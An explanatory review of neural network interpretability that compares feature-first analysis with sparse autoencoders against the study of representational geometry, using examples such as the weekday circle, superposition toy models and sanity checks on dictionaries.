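# Features before geometry: the order of analysis in neural network interpretability

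## What are features, what is representational geometry, and which comes first?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Much of it concerns the numbers the network computes in between. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token in the input. This vector, called an *activation*, is often thousands of numbers long. It is also a point in activation space, which has one dimension for each of those numbers.

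Some researchers look in this space for *features*, the separate properties of the input that the network represents, such as whether a text is in French. Others study its *representational geometry*, meaning the distances and angles between activations or between feature directions, and the subspaces and curves on which they lie. Researchers can start with either and use the results to study the other.

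### Why single neurons are poor units

The simplest candidate for a unit of analysis is the neuron, a single coordinate of the activation. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024), a set of course notes, contrasts the "local" hypothesis, that individual neurons correspond to individual concepts, with the "distributed" hypothesis, that each neuron helps encode many concepts. Some neurons fit the local hypothesis, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of neurons in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons that respond to such a mix of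 inputs are usually called *polysemantic*.

Single neurons may respond to several features partly because the neuron axes are a poor choice of axes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, gives the example of two features that lie exactly along two neuron axes. If both features are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both, but the features are still at right angles and no information is lost. Each feature can still be read separately along its rotated direction. This is a reason to take directions in activation space as the units, and to treat the neuron axes as a special case.

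### Features as directions

The *linear representation hypothesis* makes this idea precise. In the notation of Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, an activation x is a weighted sum of feature vectors:

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Each v is a unit vector that stands for one feature, and each a is the strength of that feature on the current input. A *discrete feature* is one such direction with its strength. The classic illustration comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". If the directions are nearly at right angles and most of the strengths are zero, the inner product of x with vᵢ is approximately aᵢ. Elhage and colleagues add that the strengths are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, so only the step from strengths to activation is linear.

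A space of n dimensions has room for at most n directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are almost at right angles. *Superposition* is the use of overlapping directions to represent more features than there are dimensions. The overlap causes interference, because an active feature looks like a weak activation of every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues showed superposition in very small networks trained to compress artificial features and recover them. When five features were active most of the time, a network with two dimensions kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, it stored extra ones by letting the directions overlap.

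Shi and colleagues work out a simple case with two features and one dimension. Each feature is independently present (1) with probability p and otherwise absent (0), and the activation is the first feature minus the second. A positive activation means that the first feature is present, and a negative one means that the second is. The ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can therefore decode both features. Applied to the activation, it recovers the first, and applied to the activation with its sign flipped, it recovers the second. This decoder fails only when both features are present, because they cancel. If p is 0.01, it accounts for about 99 per cent of the variance of each feature. The best linear decoder accounts for 50 per cent, however rare the features are.

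In a real network nobody knows the directions in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a model trained to estimate them from a large collection of activations. It has two parts. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength fᵢ(x) for each entry in a dictionary, using a matrix multiplication and a ReLU, so that no strength is negative. The decoder multiplies each strength by a learned direction dᵢ and adds up the results, along with a constant vector b, to give a rebuilt activation x̂:

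x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

The directions dᵢ are the *atoms* of the dictionary. Training adjusts the encoder and the atoms together to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction. The remaining term penalises using many atoms at once or at high strength, and λ sets the balance between the two. Without a sparsity penalty, a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions could reconstruct every activation in infinitely many ways, and nothing in the objective would favour an interpretable one. Some versions replace the sum of strengths with a fixed limit on how many atoms may be active. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons.

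An atom is what the training procedure returns. Only further tests can show whether it corresponds to a feature, meaning something the network represents. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

### The days of the week on a circle

A list of directions leaves out how the directions relate. The standard example is the days of the week. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) grouped the atoms of a sparse autoencoder and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, both language models, represent the seven days around a circle in calendar order. Sunday is next to Monday, and Thursday is on the opposite side. The circle lies in a two-dimensional plane within a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Seeing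 it requires a method such as principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, so that the vectors can be plotted in two dimensions.

Interpretability researchers use the word *manifold* to mean a curved, low-dimensional shape on which activations lie as a concept varies. Real activations may not satisfy the strict mathematical definition. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, admit that their own use of the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope". They show such shapes in the language model Llama 3.1 8B for days, age, temperature and colour.

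Representational geometry here means either the shape that activations trace out, as in the examples just given, or the way the directions of a given set of discrete features are arranged. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied the second in a small model that compressed lists of the words occurring in stretches of Wikipedia text. Each word was a separate feature by construction, but the directions for the twelve months still formed a circle, because months close together in the calendar tend to appear in the same passages. A circle can therefore appear among discrete features, so finding one does not show whether the network represents anything between its points.

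### One-dimensional and multidimensional features

Chris Olah addressed this problem in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, partly in response to the weekday result. He argued that earlier statements of the linear representation hypothesis, including his own group's, had mixed up two claims. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional, a single direction with a strength. The second is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which means the network combines them by addition and represents a more intense feature by scaling up the same vector. Olah thought the second claim was much deeper, and it allows features with several dimensions.

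A one-dimensional feature can vary only in strength, but a multidimensional feature can also vary in kind, as "day of the week" varies from Monday to Sunday. Scaling restricts the possible shapes of the manifold, because meaning must stay fixed along each ray from zero while intensity changes. A change of meaning therefore requires a change of angle. The weekday data roughly fit this pattern. Engels and colleagues report that the direction of greatest variation is usually an intensity, which appears as the radius of the circle and makes the whole figure closer to a cone.

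Bhalla and colleagues write the generalised hypothesis as a sum with one term for each active concept, where each term is a point on that concept's manifold. If every manifold is a single ray, the sum reduces to the ordinary linear representation hypothesis.

A shape could be one multidimensional feature or several one-dimensional ones. Engels and colleagues distinguish the two cases statistically. They call a feature *irreducible* if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be reducible because they vary independently, and breeds of dog because they are never active together. Olah suggested looking for continuity. If a network represented "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence for a single continuous feature. The two criteria can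 disagree, because the statistical definition does not require anything to lie between the days.

The evidence that the weekday circle is continuous has weakened. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very early on" and "very late on" moved a day's representation towards the day before or the day after. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift in Llama 3.1 8B, but it was no more than about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. In sentences where the model had to predict an hour, they then moved a day's activation halfway to a neighbouring day along the circle, which changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push in a direction outside the plane of the circle that separated "early" from "late" changed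 it by between one and two hours. Uncertainty between two days mostly pulled activations inwards along one day's ray, so it did not fill the gaps between days either. They interpret these results as evidence that the model has seven discrete states that happen to lie in a circle. They limit the claim to weekdays, which have only seven values, and leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

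### What each kind of test can answer

To understand the weekday case, we have to distinguish what we can detect in an activation from what the network does with it. Researchers in this field often use four tests to answer different questions.

A *probe* is a simple model, usually linear, trained to read a named property from activations. It tests whether the information is present in a form that the probe can extract. Success does not show that the network uses the information. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 solved only 8 of 49 problems of the form "Two days from Monday is", even though it has the circle of days. A probe can also fail when the information is present. In the example with two features in one dimension, a linear probe recovers at most half the variance, but a decoder with a ReLU recovers nearly all of it.

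Researchers use a *reconstruction test* to check whether a description is complete. They keep only the chosen features, or only the chosen plane, rebuild the activation from them, and measure either how much of the activation's variance is preserved or how well the network performs when the rebuilt activation replaces the original. Performance is the more demanding standard, since a component with little variance may still matter to the output. Olah similarly warned against dismissing a manifold's later principal components as noise when the first few show a clean shape, because the later ones may be needed to get the distances between points right.

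*Ablation* and *patching* test whether the network uses a feature or subspace that the researcher has found. In an ablation, the researcher removes it by setting it to zero or to its average value, and sees which outputs change. In a patch, the researcher replaces part of an activation with its value on another input, and sees whether the output changes accordingly. Patching is the more specific test, because the researcher can predict what the new output should be, rather than only that the original output should get worse. An ablation that changes nothing is hard to interpret, since another part of the activation may carry the same information.

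Engels and colleagues combined the two on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They replaced the starting day's position on the circle with the ideal position of another day, and set everything else in that activation to its average. In the early layers, this moved the answer almost as much as swapping in the entire layer from a prompt about the other day. So those models use a day's position on the circle to do weekday arithmetic.

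Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on a scale that fits these tests fairly well. The lower claims, which probes test, are that a feature is present or that its value can be recovered. The next claim is that a reconstruction can replace the original activation, and the one after that is that intervening on the feature changes behaviour. The highest is that an account predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. They separately list the claim that the right directions have been found, which none of the four tests establishes by itself.

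### Two orders of work, and a third possibility

In *features-first* analysis, researchers find discrete features before they study how those features are arranged. They train a sparse autoencoder on activations from varied text, work out what its atoms respond to, and only then look for any shape by finding groups of atoms that belong together. Bau describes the aim behind the work of Elhage and colleagues as enumeration, a complete inventory of what a network represents.

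In the *geometry-first* order, researchers study the shape of the activations before listing discrete features, or without ever listing them. Bhalla and colleagues obtained their pictures of age and colour by writing sentences that differed mainly in the value of one concept, collecting the activations and applying PCA. Gupta and colleagues averaged the activations for each weekday and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. Neither group used a dictionary, but both had to decide beforehand which concept to vary.

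A method can also look for features and geometry at once if its basic units are subspaces or curved shapes instead of single directions. Bhalla and colleagues call for such methods, but they think grouping the atoms of existing sparse autoencoders is the best option until those methods are available.

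## Why look for the features first?

Gupta and colleagues could study the weekday circle because they had already decided to study weekdays. The most practical reason to find features first is that a researcher who does not know which concepts a network represents does not know what to vary in the inputs or which labels to use when averaging activations. The other two reasons are mathematical. Each activation adds many features together, so the overall shape of the activations can hide the part a researcher wants to see. Even a clean set of distances between activations can fit more than one account of what the network represents.

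### Finding variables that nobody thought to probe for

Researchers disagree about how useful sparse autoencoders are. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the disagreement to a difference between tasks that involve known concepts and tasks that involve unknown ones. In the first kind, the researcher already has a concept and wants to detect it in a text or make a model write about it. In the second, the researcher is trying to find the concept, for example by asking what popular headlines have in common or what a model represents while it adds two numbers. An unknown concept can still be a familiar one. "Surprise" is unknown in this sense if the researcher could not have said beforehand that it predicts clicks.

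The disappointing results come from tests on known concepts. In an evaluation that Peng and colleagues review, Kantamneni and colleagues built 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained classifiers on the activations of the language model Gemma 2 9B. Classifiers that read the strengths of a sparse autoencoder's atoms did no better than classifiers that read the activations directly. Wu and colleagues found much the same with 500 concepts, and also that asking a model to mention a concept worked better than increasing the strength of the matching atom.

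Peng and colleagues think we should expect sparse autoencoders to offer no advantage over probes when labelled examples are available. A sparse autoencoder computes its reconstruction from the activation, so the reconstruction cannot hold more information about a concept than the activation does, and we may as well train a probe on the activation itself. But a sparse autoencoder can learn a dictionary of features without anyone first choosing a concept to look for, which a probe requires.

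Movva and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on text embeddings, vectors that each summarise a whole text. They selected the features whose strengths predicted how many readers engaged with a news headline, and had a language model describe what activated each one. They used these descriptions as hypotheses about what predicts engagement. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those produced by selecting embedding coordinates directly or prompting a language model for ideas, and human raters found them more helpful.

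Lindsey and colleagues used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder to study how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active, and the second line did end in "rabbit". Intervening on these features confirmed that the model was planning the rhyme. When the researchers asked the model to add 36 and 59, they found one feature for a final digit of 5 and another for adding a number near 40 to a number near 50. Researchers could have tested for either feature with a probe, but only if they had guessed that the model adds this way.

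An atom can also be useful for discovery when it is too inaccurate for detection. For example, an atom that misses half of all headlines phrased as questions detects questions poorly, but it can still lead a researcher to suspect that questions attract readers. The researcher can then label the headlines directly and test the idea without the atom.

The argument is stronger against methods that need a concept in advance than against geometry, since PCA and clustering don't need one either. Movva and colleagues' comparison with raw embedding coordinates comes closest to a direct test, but single coordinates are a very crude form of geometry. A dictionary also builds in assumptions about shape, since each atom is a straight direction. Preferring features to an unsupervised look at the geometry therefore requires a further reason.

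### Large features can hide small ones

One reason to look for the features first is that activations are sums of features. Suppose a network represents the day of the week on a circle of radius 1, and the formality of a text along a direction perpendicular to the circle's plane. If all positions on the circle are equally common, the variance along each of the circle's two axes is 0.5. If formality has a variance of 9 and is independent of the day, the total variance is 0.5 + 0.5 + 9 = 10.

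The first principal component is therefore formality, with 90 per cent of the total. Along this component, the activations form a line. The second component adds one axis of the circle, with 5 per cent, but the plot is then a band about four times as spread out one way as the other, and nobody would see a circle in it. Formality also dominates the distances between activations. The squared distance between two randomly chosen activations is 20 on average, and 18 of that comes from formality, so a method that groups activations by distance will mostly group them by formality.

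In three dimensions the problem is easy to fix, because a plot of the second and third components shows the circle perfectly. But real activations have thousands of dimensions. If a hundred unrelated directions vary more than the circle does, its axes are components 101 and 102, one of more than 5,000 pairs among the first 102 components. If an unrelated direction has the same variance as the circle's axes, PCA cannot separate the three and may return mixtures of them, in which case no pair of components shows the circle. With a dictionary that has separate atoms for the days, the researcher can rebuild the activations from those atoms alone, which removes formality however large its variance.

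A researcher who has labels can average out formality without a dictionary. If each day's average covers n sentences, formality contributes a variance of 9/n to the averages. With 100 sentences per day this is 0.09, and the plane of the circle holds about 92 per cent of the variance among the seven averages. Gupta and colleagues used such averages, and Bhalla and colleagues chose sentences that left less unrelated variance to remove. Averaging is a good answer to the mixing problem when the researcher can name and label the concept.

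Even then, averaging removes only variation that is independent of the label. Suppose that sentences about Saturday and Sunday are less formal than the rest by one standard deviation, which here is 3. The seven averages then have a variance of about 1.8 along the formality direction, more than three times the variance on either axis of the circle, and collecting more sentences does not reduce it. The plot therefore mainly separates weekdays from the weekend. Averaging also leaves only one point per label, so it cannot show whether activations fill the gaps between days.

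Dictionaries are also biased towards large features. Training penalises squared error, so the atoms in a small dictionary tend to go where they reduce the error most. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that, under certain assumptions, a dictionary too small for all the features still recovers the ones that are active most often, but they can't guarantee this for rare ones. Finding a feature that is both small and rare may require a very large dictionary.

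In the same paper, dictionary atoms depended less on the choice of data than principal components did. The researchers trained dictionaries of 16,384 atoms for two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, on different collections of text, for example one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. They counted two atoms as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. Between 26 and 59 per cent of atoms had a match in the other dictionary, while for principal components the figure was at most 15 per cent and typically about 1 per cent.

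Part of this gap comes from the counting method. When several principal components have similar variance, a small change in the data can rotate them among themselves and leave the overall shape of the activations almost unchanged. The comparison is therefore good evidence that single principal components make poor units of analysis, but much weaker evidence about whether the geometry as a whole changes with the data.

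### Distances do not determine the features

Suppose a researcher has removed everything unrelated and is left with four points, at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). They could represent two independent yes-or-no features, such as whether a sentence is a question and whether it is in the past tense, with one feature on each axis. They could also represent four positions on a circle of radius √2, such as the seasons. Either way, neighbouring corners are 2 apart and opposite corners are 2√2 apart, so the researcher cannot tell from the distances which account is right.

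Engels and colleagues' statistical criterion does not help here. If the seasons are equally common, the two coordinates vary independently, so the criterion classifies the circle as two separate features.

How the network uses the points could decide the matter. It would need to rotate the activation by 90 degrees to get from each season to the next, but it would read one coordinate and ignore the other to find out whether a sentence is a question. Intermediate cases might also differ. A date between two seasons could lie on the circle, √2 from the centre, whereas a sentence of uncertain tense could lie halfway along an edge of the square, at a distance of 1.

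Neuroscientists have studied the general problem in populations of brain cells. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) reviews how the *tuning* of neurons, the way each neuron's response depends on a stimulus, relates to the distances between the population's responses to different stimuli. Tuning determines these distances, and therefore the geometry of the responses. If two neurons respond to the angle of an edge as sine waves a quarter of a cycle apart, their joint responses trace a circle. If the waves move further apart, the circle stretches into an ellipse.

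Geometry does not determine tuning. A neuron's tuning curve is the projection of the set of responses onto one axis, and many sets of axes span the same space. Rotating the responses preserves the distances between them, but each neuron's new tuning curve is a weighted sum of the old ones and may look nothing like them.

Kriegeskorte and Wei do not treat geometry as the inferior description. If the noise is equal in all directions and does not depend on the stimulus, the distances between neural responses determine how well an ideal observer could tell any two stimuli apart. But the distances don't show whether the information is carried by a few selective neurons or spread across many. Geometry may therefore be enough for a researcher who wants to know what later layers could read from an activation, but not for one who wants to know which separate variables the network keeps.

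A dictionary, though, uses no information that the distances lack. The distances between all pairs of activations determine the whole cloud of points, except for its position, its orientation and whether it is a mirror image. Rotating the cloud would rotate the best dictionary by the same amount and leave the feature strengths on every input unchanged. The dictionary singles out particular directions because its designers added the assumption that only a few features are active at once.

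Peng and colleagues (2026) show how much follows from this assumption. Suppose there are M features, at most K of them are active on any input, and their weighted sum gives every activation exactly. Suppose also that every combination of K features occurs, at sufficiently varied strengths, and that no small group of directions comes close to cancelling out. Then any dictionary that also describes every activation exactly, and whose directions also do not cancel, must use at least K of its directions on some input. If it has fewer than M directions, it must use at least 2K of them on some input. If it has the same M and K, it is the original dictionary in a different order.

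The four corners do not satisfy these conditions because the strengths never vary, so a sparse autoencoder may well give the wrong answer for them. Two atoms along the axes can reach a corner with strength 1 each, a total of 2. One atom pointing straight at the corner can reach it with strength √2, or about 1.41. The usual sparsity penalty therefore favours four atoms, one per corner, even if the network has two yes-or-no features. The researcher would find an atom for "question in the past tense" and might never learn that the network represents tense separately.

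The theorem also assumes that such features exist. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that so strong a conclusion could lead a reader to doubt this assumption, since sparse autoencoders that differ only in their random starting values learn different features. Their own tests were more encouraging: about 70 per cent of the atoms in a dictionary of 4,096 had a close match in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072 atoms. These results come from embedding models, and the researchers suggest testing the activations inside language models next.

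### Comparing two networks

The difference between features and geometry matters when researchers ask whether two networks represent the same things. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) examined scores computed by pairing each neuron in one network with similar neurons in another. Suppose one network gives each feature its own neuron, and each neuron in the other mixes n features equally. The correlation between paired neurons is then 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features, even though the two networks represent exactly the same features.

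To test this, the researchers trained pairs of small networks to compress 64 artificial features, starting each network from different random values. The two networks in a pair spread their shared features across neurons in different ways. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network and matched atoms instead of neurons. The score rose sharply for networks with 16 neurons and for those with 32, where it came close to 1. It fell for networks with 8 neurons, possibly because the two networks had few features in common.

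Results from full-sized image classifiers were mixed. Longon and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet50, and two of a vision transformer, each trained from a different random start. Matching atoms instead of neurons raised the score in the deeper layer of both architectures and in the middle layer of the transformer, but lowered it in the middle layer of ResNet50. When they used linear regression to predict one network from the other, atoms generally predicted the other network's neurons better than neurons did, but predicting atoms from atoms usually worked less well than predicting neurons from neurons. They suspect this is because the errors of two imperfect reconstructions add up.

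Atoms also improved predictions of brain scans from people looking at photographs, by 13.9 per cent for ResNet50 and 3.5 per cent for the transformer. Nobody knows the true features of networks like these, and Longon and colleagues concede that the sparse autoencoders may have built new, more convenient representations instead of recovering hidden ones.

Scores that pair neurons are a special case, because rotating one network's activations would lower them without changing a single distance. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, extended the analysis to methods based on similarities between inputs. One of these, representational similarity analysis, computes how similar a network's activations are for every pair of inputs, does the same for a second network, and correlates the two sets of numbers. If A is the matrix whose columns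 are the feature directions, and zᵢ lists the strengths of all features on input i, then

similarity of inputs i and j = zᵢᵀ G zⱼ, where G = AᵀA

G is the table of inner products between feature directions, and shows how much each pair of features overlaps. Liu and colleagues prove that, for uncorrelated features with equal variance, the score depends only on each network's G. If both networks place n features along random directions in m dimensions, the expected score is about m/(m + n). For example, two such networks that represent the same 1,000 features in 100 dimensions would score about 0.09.

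In simulations, some pairs of networks that shared only some of their features had higher similarity scores than pairs that shared all of them, because the networks that shared all their features packed them into fewer dimensions. The formula for the score assumes that features point in random directions, which is the worst case. Networks with similar designs and training data may arrange their features alike, and the formula would then underestimate their score.

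### What a list of features leaves out

Liu and colleagues' result also shows that a list of features leaves out G. For example, seven atoms could stand for the days from Monday to Sunday, each with strength 1 on its own day. If their directions are all at right angles, every pair of days is √2 (about 1.41) apart. If the directions are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring days are 0.87 apart and days three steps apart are 1.95 apart. The list of features is the same in both cases, and the same inputs activate each atom.

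This matters even if the dictionary reconstructs every activation exactly and comes with an accurate description of every atom. Someone who received only the descriptions, and placed each feature along a random direction, would build a space in which the right features are active on the right inputs, but the days of the week would not form a circle. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use a day's position on that circle to do weekday arithmetic, so the copy would lack something those models rely on. Sending the directions as well would repair the copy, but a table of millions of numbers does not explain why the features are where they are.

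Related features tend to point in similar directions. Peng and colleagues recount that in a dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found that the atom for the Golden Gate Bridge was close to the atoms for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other places in San Francisco. A simple reading of superposition has trouble explaining this, because if features overlap only for lack of space, it shouldn't matter which ones overlap.

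Peng and colleagues suggest that some of this geometry could come from dictionary atoms that combine several features. Suppose a network has a feature for pets, one for dogs and one for cats. If a dictionary has only two atoms for them, its best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat". These atoms overlap because both contain the pet direction. With a third atom, the dictionary can give each feature its own atom, and the overlap can disappear.

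They checked this prediction on atoms that respond to words beginning with particular pairs of letters, such as "ab" and "ap". The median cosine between these atoms was 0.144 in a dictionary of about 32,000 atoms and 0.008 in one of about 131,000. At least some of the overlap in small dictionaries may therefore come from the dictionary's size.

A shared parent feature could explain why the days of the week lie near one another, but not why they lie in calendar order. But a meaningful order can come from the statistics of the text, as in Prieto and colleagues' circle of months, so it does not always reflect something the network computes with.

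### Is everything in a network a discrete feature?

Some interpretability researchers doubt that a list of features could fully describe a network's computation, even with a full account of the features' directions. They question the *strong feature hypothesis*, which holds that all of a network's computation consists of operations on discrete features, each with a meaning that a person can understand. The weak version holds only that networks represent some properties as directions. Many examples support the weak version, but finding more of them would not rule out other kinds of computation.

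A larger dictionary does not necessarily find the underlying features. With enough atoms, it could have one for every activation in its training data, and it would then reconstruct them all perfectly without explaining any of them. The four corners show the same problem on a small scale, since the extra atoms represent combinations of features instead of the individual features.

Some variables may also have no clear counterpart in the text. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times keeps a count of the repetitions. The count makes sense to someone who knows the program, but would be hard to recognise from the program's inputs and outputs. Researchers usually name an atom by looking at the texts that activate it, so they could easily dismiss such a variable as meaningless. Even when an atom is well named, researchers may not know exactly what it depends on. An atom for Arabic text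 could depend on the alphabet alone or on grammar as well.

A system can also behave as if it knew something without representing it anywhere. A chess program may choose a move because it searched millions of continuations and that move led to the best average result. The program stores the choice in a variable, but it need not store the reason. A language model's goal might likewise be spread over many separate habits, with no single direction that represents it.

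The discovery argument holds despite these doubts because it requires only that some of the important variables be discrete features. The planned rhyme was a real finding whatever else the model contains. The doubts are a more serious problem for the hope of a complete inventory. If the strong hypothesis is false, a researcher who searches a dictionary for a dangerous goal and finds no matching atom cannot conclude that the network will not pursue that goal.

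## What shows that the features found are real?

A sparse autoencoder returns a full dictionary of atoms whatever activations researchers train it on. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Heap and colleagues, who found features even in language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Getting a dictionary is therefore not evidence that its atoms correspond to anything the network represents. Researchers have mostly relied on reconstruction, probing and intervention for that evidence, and in 2025 and 2026 several groups checked how much each can prove.

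### Reconstruction

Researchers score reconstruction in two ways. *Variance explained* is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the activations, so a perfect reconstruction scores 1. *Recovered loss* measures how replacing the activations with their reconstructions affects a language model's loss, which is how badly it predicts the next token. Suppose the loss is 3.0 with the original activations, 3.2 with the reconstructions, and 8.0 with the activations set to zero. The reconstruction then recovers (8.0 − 3.2)/(8.0 − 3.0), or 96 per cent, of the loss. This percentage can make a reconstruction look better than it is, because setting all of a layer's activations to zero raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well.

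Korznikov and colleagues tested whether a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs activations well has also found the right directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as the true features, and made each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four types of sparse autoencoder on these activations, giving each the correct number of atoms and the correct average number of active atoms.

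When all features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, had atoms with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth type, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active atoms on every input, found 99.9 per cent. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times more common than others, all four types explained 71 per cent of the variance. TopK found 43 per cent of the features and the others found 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

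A rough calculation shows how the wrong directions can reconstruct activations so well. In a fresh set of 3,200 random directions, unrelated to the true ones, the best aligned has a cosine of about 0.35 with any given activation, and so accounts for about 12 per cent of its squared length. If we subtract that part, pick the best direction for the remainder, and repeat until we have 20 directions, about 0.88²⁰ of the squared length is left, or 8 per cent. An encoder will do worse than this search because it has to choose all its directions in one step. But a large dictionary still offers many ways to rebuild an activation from 20 directions, and we can't tell from the reconstruction error which is the true one.

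A dictionary can reconstruct activations better while recovering fewer of the true features. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a small network to compress 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions, and the network kept only 22 of them. Bal then trained TopK dictionaries of 128 atoms on the network's activations, and counted a feature as recovered if some atom had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it. With 4 active atoms per input, the dictionaries recovered all 22 features in each of three training runs. With 13 active atoms, the squared reconstruction error was about 34 times smaller, but the dictionaries recovered only 11 per cent of the features.

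Each input contained 1.6 features on average, so 13 atoms per input were far too many. They also outnumbered the dimensions, which let the dictionary reconstruct nearly any input without using the right directions. A researcher who chose between the two dictionaries by reconstruction error would have picked the wrong one. Nobody knows how many features are active in a real network, so the correct limit is also unknown.

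Reconstruction can also give the wrong strength for a feature. The usual sparsity penalty makes every strength smaller than it should be. When Bal kept the same active atoms and refitted only their strengths, the strengths in a dictionary trained with that penalty rose by 22.5 per cent on average. In a TopK dictionary, which has no such penalty, the average did not change.

### Do atoms make better probes?

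If atoms correspond to the concepts a network represents, a classifier that uses a few atoms might need less data than one that uses thousands of raw coordinates, or be less affected by labeling errors. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on the 113 yes-or-no tasks in which sparse autoencoders had shown no overall advantage. For each task, they trained a linear classifier on the 16 or 128 atoms whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples. They compared it with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, ranging from logistic regression to a small neural network.

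A researcher who tries many dictionaries and reports the best test score will find some that score well by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues guarded against this by using separate validation data to choose one method per task, and only then measuring that method on the test data. They did this once with five standard methods and once with those five plus classifiers on atoms. When classifiers on atoms were included, they were chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than with the standard methods alone.

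Classifiers on atoms also gave no meaningful improvement on average when the researchers cut the training data to as few as 2 examples, made one answer as rare as 5 per cent, or flipped up to half of the labels. They did worse than logistic regression when the test examples differed systematically from the training examples. In one such task, the classifier had to detect the phrase "living room" after a change of language. One of its eight atoms responded to mentions of living rooms, but another responded to materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant atom improved the score, so the classifier had partly relied on atoms with an accidental connection to the task.

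Google DeepMind's interpretability team had similar disappointments. Korznikov and colleagues cite a March 2025 progress update in which the team reported negative results on practical tasks and lowered the priority of research on sparse autoencoders.

Even a perfect dictionary should have no advantage over a probe when labels are available, so a dictionary that does worse in these comparisons may still have the right atoms. The results also don't count against using dictionaries for discovery. Peng and colleagues propose uses such as finding properties of a patient that predict a health outcome, or hidden concepts that bias a model's output.

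But claims that atoms are useful for discovery also need to be tested against strong baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues also used atoms to look for spurious correlations and faulty labels in their datasets, which is much closer to discovery than ordinary classification. The atoms seemed promising at first, but simple methods without a dictionary achieved similar results. The case for using atoms in discovery therefore depends on examples such as the headline study and the planned rhyme, where researchers used other methods to check what the atoms suggested.

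### Dictionaries that stay close to random

A probing score is hard to interpret without knowing what a meaningless dictionary would get. Korznikov and colleagues built three controls by preventing part of the sparse autoencoder from learning:

- In the first, the atoms were fixed random directions, and only the encoder learned when to activate them.
- In the second, the atoms could move, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
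- In the third, the encoder's directions were random and fixed, and only its activation thresholds and the atoms could learn.

The table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries of 73,728 atoms, trained on a middle layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 atoms active at a time. Guessing would give a probing score of 0.5.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one atom | Probing, five atoms | Causal editing |
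|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Atoms fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Atoms kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The causal editing test measures whether one fact can be changed without changing others. For example, the researchers replace some of the atom strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", using a selection of atoms trained for the purpose. Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of the success rates for changing the intended fact and preserving the others.

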